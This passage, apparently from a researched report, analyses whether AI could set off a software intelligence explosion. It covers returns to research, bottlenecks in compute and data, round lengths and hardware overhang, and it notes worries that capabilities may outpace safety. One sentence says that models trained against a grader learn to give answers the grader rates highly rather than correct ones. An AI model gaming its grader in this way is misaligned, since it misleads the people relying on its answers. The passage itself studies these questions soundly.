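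With the same chips, only greater efficiency increases the machine workforce. When AI learns a new task, the available compute is spread over more work, so each task gets less. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 10,000 more, its total research can't exceed that of 11,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four of the growth rates in the last table, giving half the weight to the cost of running models and leaving out the tenfold figure. This gave growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of that growth by the logarithm of the growth in staff gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

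Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimated capability indirectly from METR's time horizons:

1. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software, with the rest coming from more training compute.
3. METR's tasks suggest how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that remains.

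The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The third step in the calculation is weak, even though the result looks comfortably high. That step depends on how common very long tasks are, and Tadepalli fitted the pattern to just 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. A short decision about which experiment to run may also be harder to automate than a long programming job.

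The estimate is robust to some pessimistic assumptions. Using the lowest value for the pattern of task lengths reduces capability returns to about 1.4, as does assuming that no task can make up for another. Combining both assumptions reduces the returns to about 0.5.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them, only the capability return in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on a simplified model.

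Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the combinations. The growth rate of efficiency mattered more than everything else combined. In the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Better data on this rate would narrow the uncertainty more than any other measurement.

The model makes an explosion look easier by leaving out experimental compute. It could also make one look harder, because it never reaches full automation and counts AI with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency. The growth rates come from different periods, with the data on running costs covering April 2024 to November 2025.

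### The gain from each unit of capability

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked how much more research a company gets done when its models become slightly more capable, an approach that avoids having to list research tasks. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

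They break the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

- The first link is from research effort to efficiency. They assume that both have been growing threefold a year, which gives a returns ratio of 1.
- The second is from efficiency to capability. Across existing models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.
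- The third is from capability back to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this one, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The required strength is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Because the first link has a strength of exactly 1, the requirement is that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. This happens automatically in the fully automated version of Jones's model, but it may not in a company where people still do much of the work.

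For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's figures. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster, and a METR trial found that it slowed experienced ones. A little over a year later, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48 percent, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

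Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4 percent per point. Engineers' time is also just one part of research effort, so total effort rises by less than their productivity does.

The 9 percent figure may also be too low for the latest models. It is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity rose by half over the first 8 points and then from 1.5 to 4 times over the next 8, the recent gain would be about 13 percent a point. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

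The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the disputed growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would be enough. If it has been growing 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what companies need to measure than for judging whether acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger.

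### Returns that change over time

A returns ratio above 1 today could fall below 1 later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to produce temporary "growth spurts". If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some algorithms are also close to a limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

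The ratio could also rise, since a new kind of algorithm might make many easy improvements possible at once. β is constant in Jones's model, so the model does not represent either possibility.

Revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable models earn more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to build still better models. Progress could therefore accelerate overall even if the software returns ratio is slightly below 1. This loop is slower because it takes time to sell products and build data centres. It also falls outside the definition of a software intelligence explosion.

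### Measured acceleration

AI progress has sped up on some measures. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. This isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because companies were also hiring quickly and buying far more compute, and the speedup began when AI still contributed little to research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this distinction with a number similar to the reproduction number in epidemiology. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one generation of systems to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore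 be fast while the number is below 1, or unremarkable when it has just risen above 1.

Burtsev also shows that measuring one laboratory may not be enough to tell whether improvement sustains itself. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 70 percent as much at the same laboratory and 40 percent as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain the process alone, but together they would, because each improvement leads to others worth 110 percent as much in total. Published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs all create such links between laboratories, but Burtsev doesn't estimate how strong the links are.

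Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is more direct evidence than surveys of engineers or counts of code, because it concerns the pace of AI development itself. It counts against a strong feedback loop already being under way, but a weak one could exist without having doubled the pace. In the worked case with r = 1.2, the growth rate doubles only after efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, nearly four years after machines take over all the research.

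## Whether shortages of computing, data or people stop the loop

A returns ratio above 1 leads to an intelligence explosion only if AI labour is all that research needs. Research also needs computing, because a machine researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train some models to find out whether it works. A thousand copies of that researcher can produce a thousand ideas, but they have the same number of chips to test them on as one copy had. The copies can make each test more efficient, but after that, progress depends on how many experiments the chips can run. As the easy ideas run out, each further improvement takes more experiments to find.

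### How labour and experiments combine

How much a shortage of compute matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but the scarce input limits output if σ is below 1.

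The usual formula for research effort is

R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

E is experimental compute, L is research labour (human and machine), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose E, L and R all start at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2 ÷ (1/E + 1/L). With compute unchanged, ten times as much labour gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8, times the research effort, and even unlimited labour gives only twice as much.

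| σ | Research effort with 10× labour | With 1,000× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

The cap is lower if compute has more weight. With γ at two-thirds and σ at 0.5, unlimited labour raises research effort by only half.

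Whitfill and Wu apply this to a software intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, a returns ratio above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no cap, but labour produces only part of it, so the returns ratio has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ). With equal weights, this threshold is 2. The highest central estimate of the ratio so far is 1.89, for language models.

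The cap also rises in proportion to compute. The value of σ therefore partly determines whether an intelligence explosion requires continued growth in computing or would just happen faster with it.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could replace compute quite easily.

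Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments each company could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. They made this change because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a very large one. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

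The two results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-scale experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its unit price fell, as they would if compute could replace labour. But when compute is priced by the full-scale experiment, that growing share went to something whose relative price was rising, which suggests that companies had no good substitute for it.

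The data are too weak to show which version is right:

- **Research compute.** Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it. They took a report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.
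- **Circularity.** The second version uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, which they had calculated from training compute. This probably accounts for much of its nearly perfect fit.
- **Staff and wages.** The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.
- **Cause and effect.** Companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better, and not because chips had become cheaper relative to staff.

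In further checks, the first estimate ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, while the second stayed near zero or below. The 0.89 came from calculating compute prices a different way. Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar, but a cap applies at values below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

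### Small experiments and large ones

AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models produce) and other research. A company would hardly spend this much if its researchers could find the answers by thinking harder. But the spending shows how valuable experiments are at today's mix of labour and compute, not how that mix would change if labour became a thousand times more plentiful.

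Some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which is another reason to expect compute to be a limit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that algorithmic efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers might discard such an improvement after testing it on a small model, and they need a large training run to use it, so training compute could run short as well as experimental compute.

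In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but he expects compute to become a serious limit only late in the process. He was replying to an Epoch AI essay that used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to five or six times. Davidson points out that in such studies the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually adopt methods that make better use of whatever is plentiful.

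Davidson gives three reasons why AI research may depend less on compute than manufacturing depends on machinery.

1. **Smaller experiments.** If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Researchers may also be able to predict how a large model will behave from a series of small ones. If they can learn as much from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments for the price of one.
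2. **Better selection.** Abler researchers can choose more promising experiments, design them better and stop the failures early. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times.
3. **Past progress.** Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments possible at the largest scale fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't.

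The argument from past progress is the most persuasive because it is based on AI research itself, but it is not decisive. While researchers could run fewer and fewer large experiments, the largest training runs kept growing, and researchers learned from each one what worked at a new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose that source of information.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold. He expects the exact value in that range to matter little until labour has grown by several factors of ten. But the table already shows a large difference when labour grows a thousandfold, which raises research effort 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1.

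He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. This is a rough personal estimate for a very demanding outcome, and a slower or smaller explosion could happen even if that outcome does not.

### Data and checkable answers

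Training data could also run short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Text written by models isn't always a good replacement. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each new model learns only from the output of the previous one, the models gradually lose rare patterns in the original data.

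Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the human text and checking what the models write. For example, they can keep only the programs that pass a set of tests and train the next model on them. In programming and mathematics, a shortage of data therefore becomes partly a shortage of compute. Algorithms can also learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress has worked this way, so data need not become a bottleneck.

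This approach works only when a program can check the answer, which rules out questions such as whether a company's strategy is sound. Developers can have people or another model grade the answers, but that trains the model to give answers the grader rates highly, which aren't always correct. They can also wait for real results, but running more copies of the model doesn't make those arrive sooner.

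AI research is easier to check than most work, but some parts of it are much harder to check than others. An engineer can measure within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new network design is better may take a large training run, which uses up scarce experimental compute.

### Human judgement

If machines could do everything in AI research except choose its direction, people would become the scarce input, and the same kind of cap would apply. Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of human judgement could be removed by a better model without new factories, so it matters how quickly models are acquiring that judgement.

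In July 2026 METR tested whether agents benefit as much as people do from a bigger research budget. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with the volunteers that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run.

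They compare this to picking apples. An agent quickly takes everything within reach, and further searching finds little until a better model can reach higher. If so, adding copies is a poor substitute for improving the model. But the evidence is limited because it covers one task and METR drew the agents' curve from a single run.

Tests of research ideas are just as hard to interpret. Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 natural language processing researchers write project ideas or judge them without knowing which came from an AI. The judges rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers'. In a follow-up study, researchers carried out some of the projects, and ratings then fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. High ratings for an idea nobody has tried are therefore weak evidence of research taste.

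### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

These shortages could hold back some abilities while others accelerate. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, the feedback loop includes only the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Better algorithms make AI better at finding further improvements, and this can continue even if AI gets no better at other tasks, such as running a hospital.

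Whether broad abilities accelerate too depends on how much each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds to them. If every doubling adds the same amount, broad abilities accelerate along with the algorithms. If each doubling adds less than the last, for instance because data about hospital management are scarce, their improvement may stay steady or even slow down. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring major results in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in less tidy fields remained slow.

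AI models already perform unevenly across AI research tasks. Developers report that their recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

This unevenness can also limit an acceleration to a temporary spurt. In the earlier example, two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI improves only one of them. At first, a 1 percent improvement in that process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once AI has made the process ten times as efficient, it accounts for only an eleventh of the remaining cost, and another 1 percent improvement raises overall efficiency by just 0.09 percent. The feedback loop weakens with each improvement, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

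A temporary spurt of progress could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm are improving fastest with AI's help. If nearly all the gains come from work that is easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, a stall is more likely. But a narrow system could also discover a method with much wider uses. A method for learning from very few examples, or for continuing to learn while in use, would relieve the shortage of data in many other fields.

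### When the stock of chips can grow

The stock of chips would grow over several years. Estimates of recent growth in AI computing capacity range from about 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year. If compute limits research and this growth continues, research effort can grow just as fast. Research inputs have recently grown at a similar rate, so progress could continue at roughly its present pace even with a low σ. For progress to accelerate, AI would also have to make the supply of compute grow faster and faster.

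Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe how this could happen in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Each type in the table adds a feedback loop to the previous type.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What must happen before the newest loop pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Developers train or update a model |
| AI-technology | Algorithms and chip technology | Factories make the new chips and companies install them |
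| Full-stack | Algorithms, chip technology and chip production | Companies build more factories, equipment and power supplies |

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, has contributed to the first two loops. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 percent and simplified a circuit in a future Google AI chip. Google could use the faster training code straight away, but it could not use the circuit until a factory had made the chip. Expanding production is slower still, because it takes construction workers, specialised machines and electricity as well as a design.

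In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the software and revenue feedback loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the revenue loop 0.25, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone. The revenue loop could sustain acceleration even without better algorithms if capability raised revenue enough and revenue bought enough training compute and data.

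Individual companies already benefit from this loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But much of the money comes from investors who expect future revenue, so spending can grow faster than sales for a while, and it can fall suddenly if investors change their minds.

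The loop still looks weak in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition can also block spending on data centres, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

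## How long each round of improvement takes

Every feedback loop takes time, including the revenue loop, and the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend largely on the length of each round.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The best-known version of the speed explosion, in which doublings of computing speed take two years, then one, then six months, comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. The original model, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is slightly different. Its designers become more numerous instead of faster, because a fixed yearly budget buys more machine scientists as computing gets cheaper:

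dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, x is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R is the yearly budget. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff set A so that the price of computing would halve every four years if the community stayed the same size. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, so even a very large cut in spending has a fairly modest effect.

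Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity and took its appearance in the equations as a sign that they stop being valid. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

The version with halving times needs three assumptions:

- The designers' thinking time is the only limit on progress.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought.
- New chips are ready as soon as the designers finish.

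The last assumption fails almost immediately. On this timetable, the tenth doubling would have to take a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, including making and installing the chips. An advanced chip spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory before packaging and testing, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

The assumption of equal difficulty can be relaxed a little. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate set by their total power. He found that growth is still singular if power rises with the square of knowledge, but only exponential if power rises in proportion to knowledge. Rounds of design behave similarly. Suppose the first takes two years. If computers in the nth round are n² times as fast as the first ones, all the rounds together take 3.3 years. If they are only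 n times as fast, the total has no limit, although it takes about 12,000 rounds to pass 20 years.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely at exponents just above 1. If x starts at 1 and dx/dt = x^1.1, x becomes infinite at t = 10. With an exponent of 1.01, this happens at t = 100. The closer the exponent is to 1, the later x becomes infinite, but it still does so in finite time unless the exponent falls to 1.

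### Continuous growth and separate rounds

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord points out that real feedback comes in rounds, and gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well. A round of AI research can last months or years, so a continuous equation may describe it badly.

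Suppose that AI capability, A, grows at a rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, so that dA/dt = A² with time in years, capability that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year and each adds A², capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the years that follow. It still grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date.

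If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, growth cannot be singular, however large the gains from each round. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that also appears in studies of populations and epidemics. It is easy to confuse with doubling time, which depends on the size of the gain as well:

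doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(level after the round ÷ level before it)

Doubling time depends on how much each round improves the level as well as how long the round takes, so a one-second round that doubles the level has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. In the example with yearly rounds, the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about 34 days in the fifth, although every round still takes a year. Most published trends in AI, including METR's time horizons, are reported as doubling times, and a fall in doubling time does not show that rounds are getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

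### When growth can become singular

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length and gains of any size. Growth is singular if it meets both of these conditions, and only then:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition easily cannot make up for failing the other. If the condition on time fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. Even infinitely many rounds might achieve very little if the condition on gains fails, since gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never total more than 1.

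Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Growth is not singular, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, has no limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level. Growth is singular, because the total time is finite and the level still rises without limit.

The practical results are almost the reverse of what the labels suggest. If the level starts at 1, the case with huge gains reaches a 620-digit number in about two years. The case with tiny gains takes about 100 years to become infinite, and halfway there it has added just 69 to its starting level. Before it became infinite, each round would have to take less time than light needs to cross an atom. The theorem shows that shrinking rounds, rather than growing gains, cause a singularity, but it is a poor guide to whether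 growth will be fast enough to matter.

### Rounds with a minimum length

Suppose that the first round takes 12 months, each later round is 20 percent shorter, and no round can take less than a month. The twelfth round takes 12 × 0.8¹¹, or about 1.03 months. The first twelve rounds together take

12 × (1 − 0.8¹²) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 56 months.

From then on, there is one round a month. Only 16 rounds fit into 60 months, whereas infinitely many would fit without the minimum. Further growth depends on how much each round adds.

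| Gain from each round | Growth in the first year | Level at month 60, starting from 1 | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the starting level | 1.1× | 2.6 | adds 1.2 |
| 10% of the current level | 1.1× | 4.6 | 3.1× |
| 50% of the current level | 1.5× | 657 | 130× |
| 100% of the current level | 2× | 65,536 | 4,096× |

The minimum length of a round also has a large effect. If it were three months, a gain of 50 percent per round would produce about 5-fold growth a year instead of 130-fold.

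The example probably exaggerates growth, because it keeps the gain from each round constant as the rounds get shorter. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can do only a twelfth as much training and testing in a month as in a year. Better algorithms and better-chosen experiments would have to make up the difference.

### How long real rounds take

Ord gives rough estimates of how long different kinds of improvement take. An AI system could redesign a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips, would take decades.

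Published training times are consistent with this picture. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 language model took less than two months on 2,048 chips. It then trained reasoning models from V3 on 512 chips, which took about 198 hours for an experimental version and 80 hours for the final one, R1. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the runs. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and leading developers have since put much more compute into post-training.

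For hardware, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long companies wait between deciding to expand and using the new capacity. The estimate does not cover chip design. Google said it designed, built and installed its first AI chip, the TPU, in 15 months, which it considered fast.

| Round | Approximate length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign a scaffold | Seconds, plus testing | Ord |
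| Post-train a reasoning model | 12 days for two runs | DeepSeek |
| Pretrain a language model | Less than 2 months | DeepSeek |
| Buy tens of thousands of GPUs | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Design and install a new chip | 15 months | Google |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
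| Replace the lithography technique | Decades | Ord |

### Which rounds could get shorter

Scaffold changes are already quick to make, but somebody has to run the agent on real tasks to see whether they help. Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same, so its speed matters less than it seems.

Post-training rounds might get longer. When a model practises on tasks that take a day, each attempt has to run for a day before it can be graded. Running more copies produces more attempts but doesn't shorten them.

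Pretraining could get much shorter if developers used better algorithms to save time rather than to train more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and a model takes 60 days to train, an equally capable one would take 24 days a year later and about 10 days the year after that. Ord considers a loop in which each AI system speeds up the training of its successor. He expects the training time to reach a minimum eventually.

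Each round takes time partly because the steps of a training run have to happen in order, and Trammell notes that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten the sequence. Developers can't avoid it by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a data store large enough to hold them all.

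Hardware rounds have more obvious room to get faster. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, at least three times as fast as usual. Epoch AI suggests that companies could also spend more up front and apply for permits before they have the money to build, and that robots might eventually speed up construction. Chip factories would be harder to speed up, because the equipment to upgrade one takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and raise the share of chips that work.

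Yet Epoch AI expects hardware rounds to get longer, because larger expansions require slower kinds of construction. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but buying $300 billion worth of computing may require new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, though it considers four months plausible. If the delay is a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends suggest. The largest data centres showed little sign of this slowdown by May 2026, when their capacity was still growing about 3.3-fold a year.

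In a software intelligence explosion, each round of improvement could take weeks or months from the start. If every round required new chip factories, the first rounds would each take several years, and rounds wouldn't get much shorter until AI had transformed construction and manufacturing.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. If they reach a minimum, and each round improves AI by a constant proportion, he expects four phases:

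1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out, and growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling.

Only the second phase is super-exponential. In the worked example, it lasts for the first 56 months, and the monthly rounds after that make up the third phase.

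The ceiling in the fourth phase may be far below the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits well below those of other technologies, and a system may lack training data for some skills. The process could also stall early because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Ord therefore warns against assuming that a system produced by an intelligence explosion would be a perfect reasoner.

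### What measurements can show

Whether growth is singular depends on every future round, so Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle it. In the worked example, the first twelve rounds are the same with or without the one-month minimum. The data from the first 56 months therefore fit a curve that becomes infinite at month 60, and no one could tell from them that growth will later depart from that curve.

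Rising growth rates do not guarantee that capability becomes infinite in finite time either. If capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it increases about 310-fold in a year but is still finite at every later date. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also ask how those returns are changing and how short rounds can get. Engineers can partly answer the last question by finding out what takes up the time in each round.

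Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delays with a different model. If his reproduction number, R, is above 1 and research is very fast, the effects of small improvements grow at a rate close to

ln R ÷ τ,

where τ is the time between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. If R is 2 and τ is six months, the effects can at most double every six months. More researchers or chips cannot raise this limit unless they also increase R or shorten the delay.

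Unlike Ord, Burtsev uses a threshold that applies at a particular time. Researchers could in principle measure whether R is above 1 today, though nobody has done so. The two positions are compatible, because Burtsev does not claim crossing the threshold leads to endless growth. In his model, R can rise above 1 for a while and then fall as research gets harder.

Change can also be very rapid with a fixed delay. In Burtsev's scenarios, AI takes 72 years to go from general intelligence to superintelligence without feedback, and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback he considers. The transition can be shorter than the six-month delay because gains from earlier research are still arriving. Burtsev chose the delay, the strength of feedback and the two thresholds for illustration, so the scenarios are not forecasts.

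A shorter delay does not always make the transition faster either. In another of his scenarios, competing laboratories that share little have a delay of about 3.6 months but take 6.1 years to cover the same distance. A more open group takes only 2.8 years despite a six-month delay, because each laboratory builds on the others' improvements.

### A constant tenfold speed-up

Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no singularity or lasting acceleration, would give a company three months ahead of a rival a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the company released a model every six months, each release would bring five years' worth of change. Ord worries that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones appeared. AI capabilities might also advance faster than safety research and public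 understanding.

Solomonoff had a similar concern about a scientific community a hundred times as large as the one in 1985. He imagined relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He wrote that people had already had decades to decide how to use nuclear energy and had not done very well.

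## Which condition is met first, and the dates forecast

How suddenly an intelligence explosion starts depends partly on whether the hardware or the software is ready first. If computers become powerful enough to run a machine researcher long before anyone has the software, many fast copies of the first working program can run straight away. Researchers call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. If the software comes first, the program will be slow and expensive to run, and progress will depend on how fast hardware improves.

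Suppose that a laboratory's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, and that in year 0 this capacity is just enough to run one machine researcher at human speed.

| When the software is ready | What the laboratory can run at first |
|---|---|
| 5 years before year 0 | One copy that takes 98 days to do a day's work |
| Year 0 | One copy at human speed |
| 5 years after | 98 copies |
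| 10 years after | About 9,500 copies |

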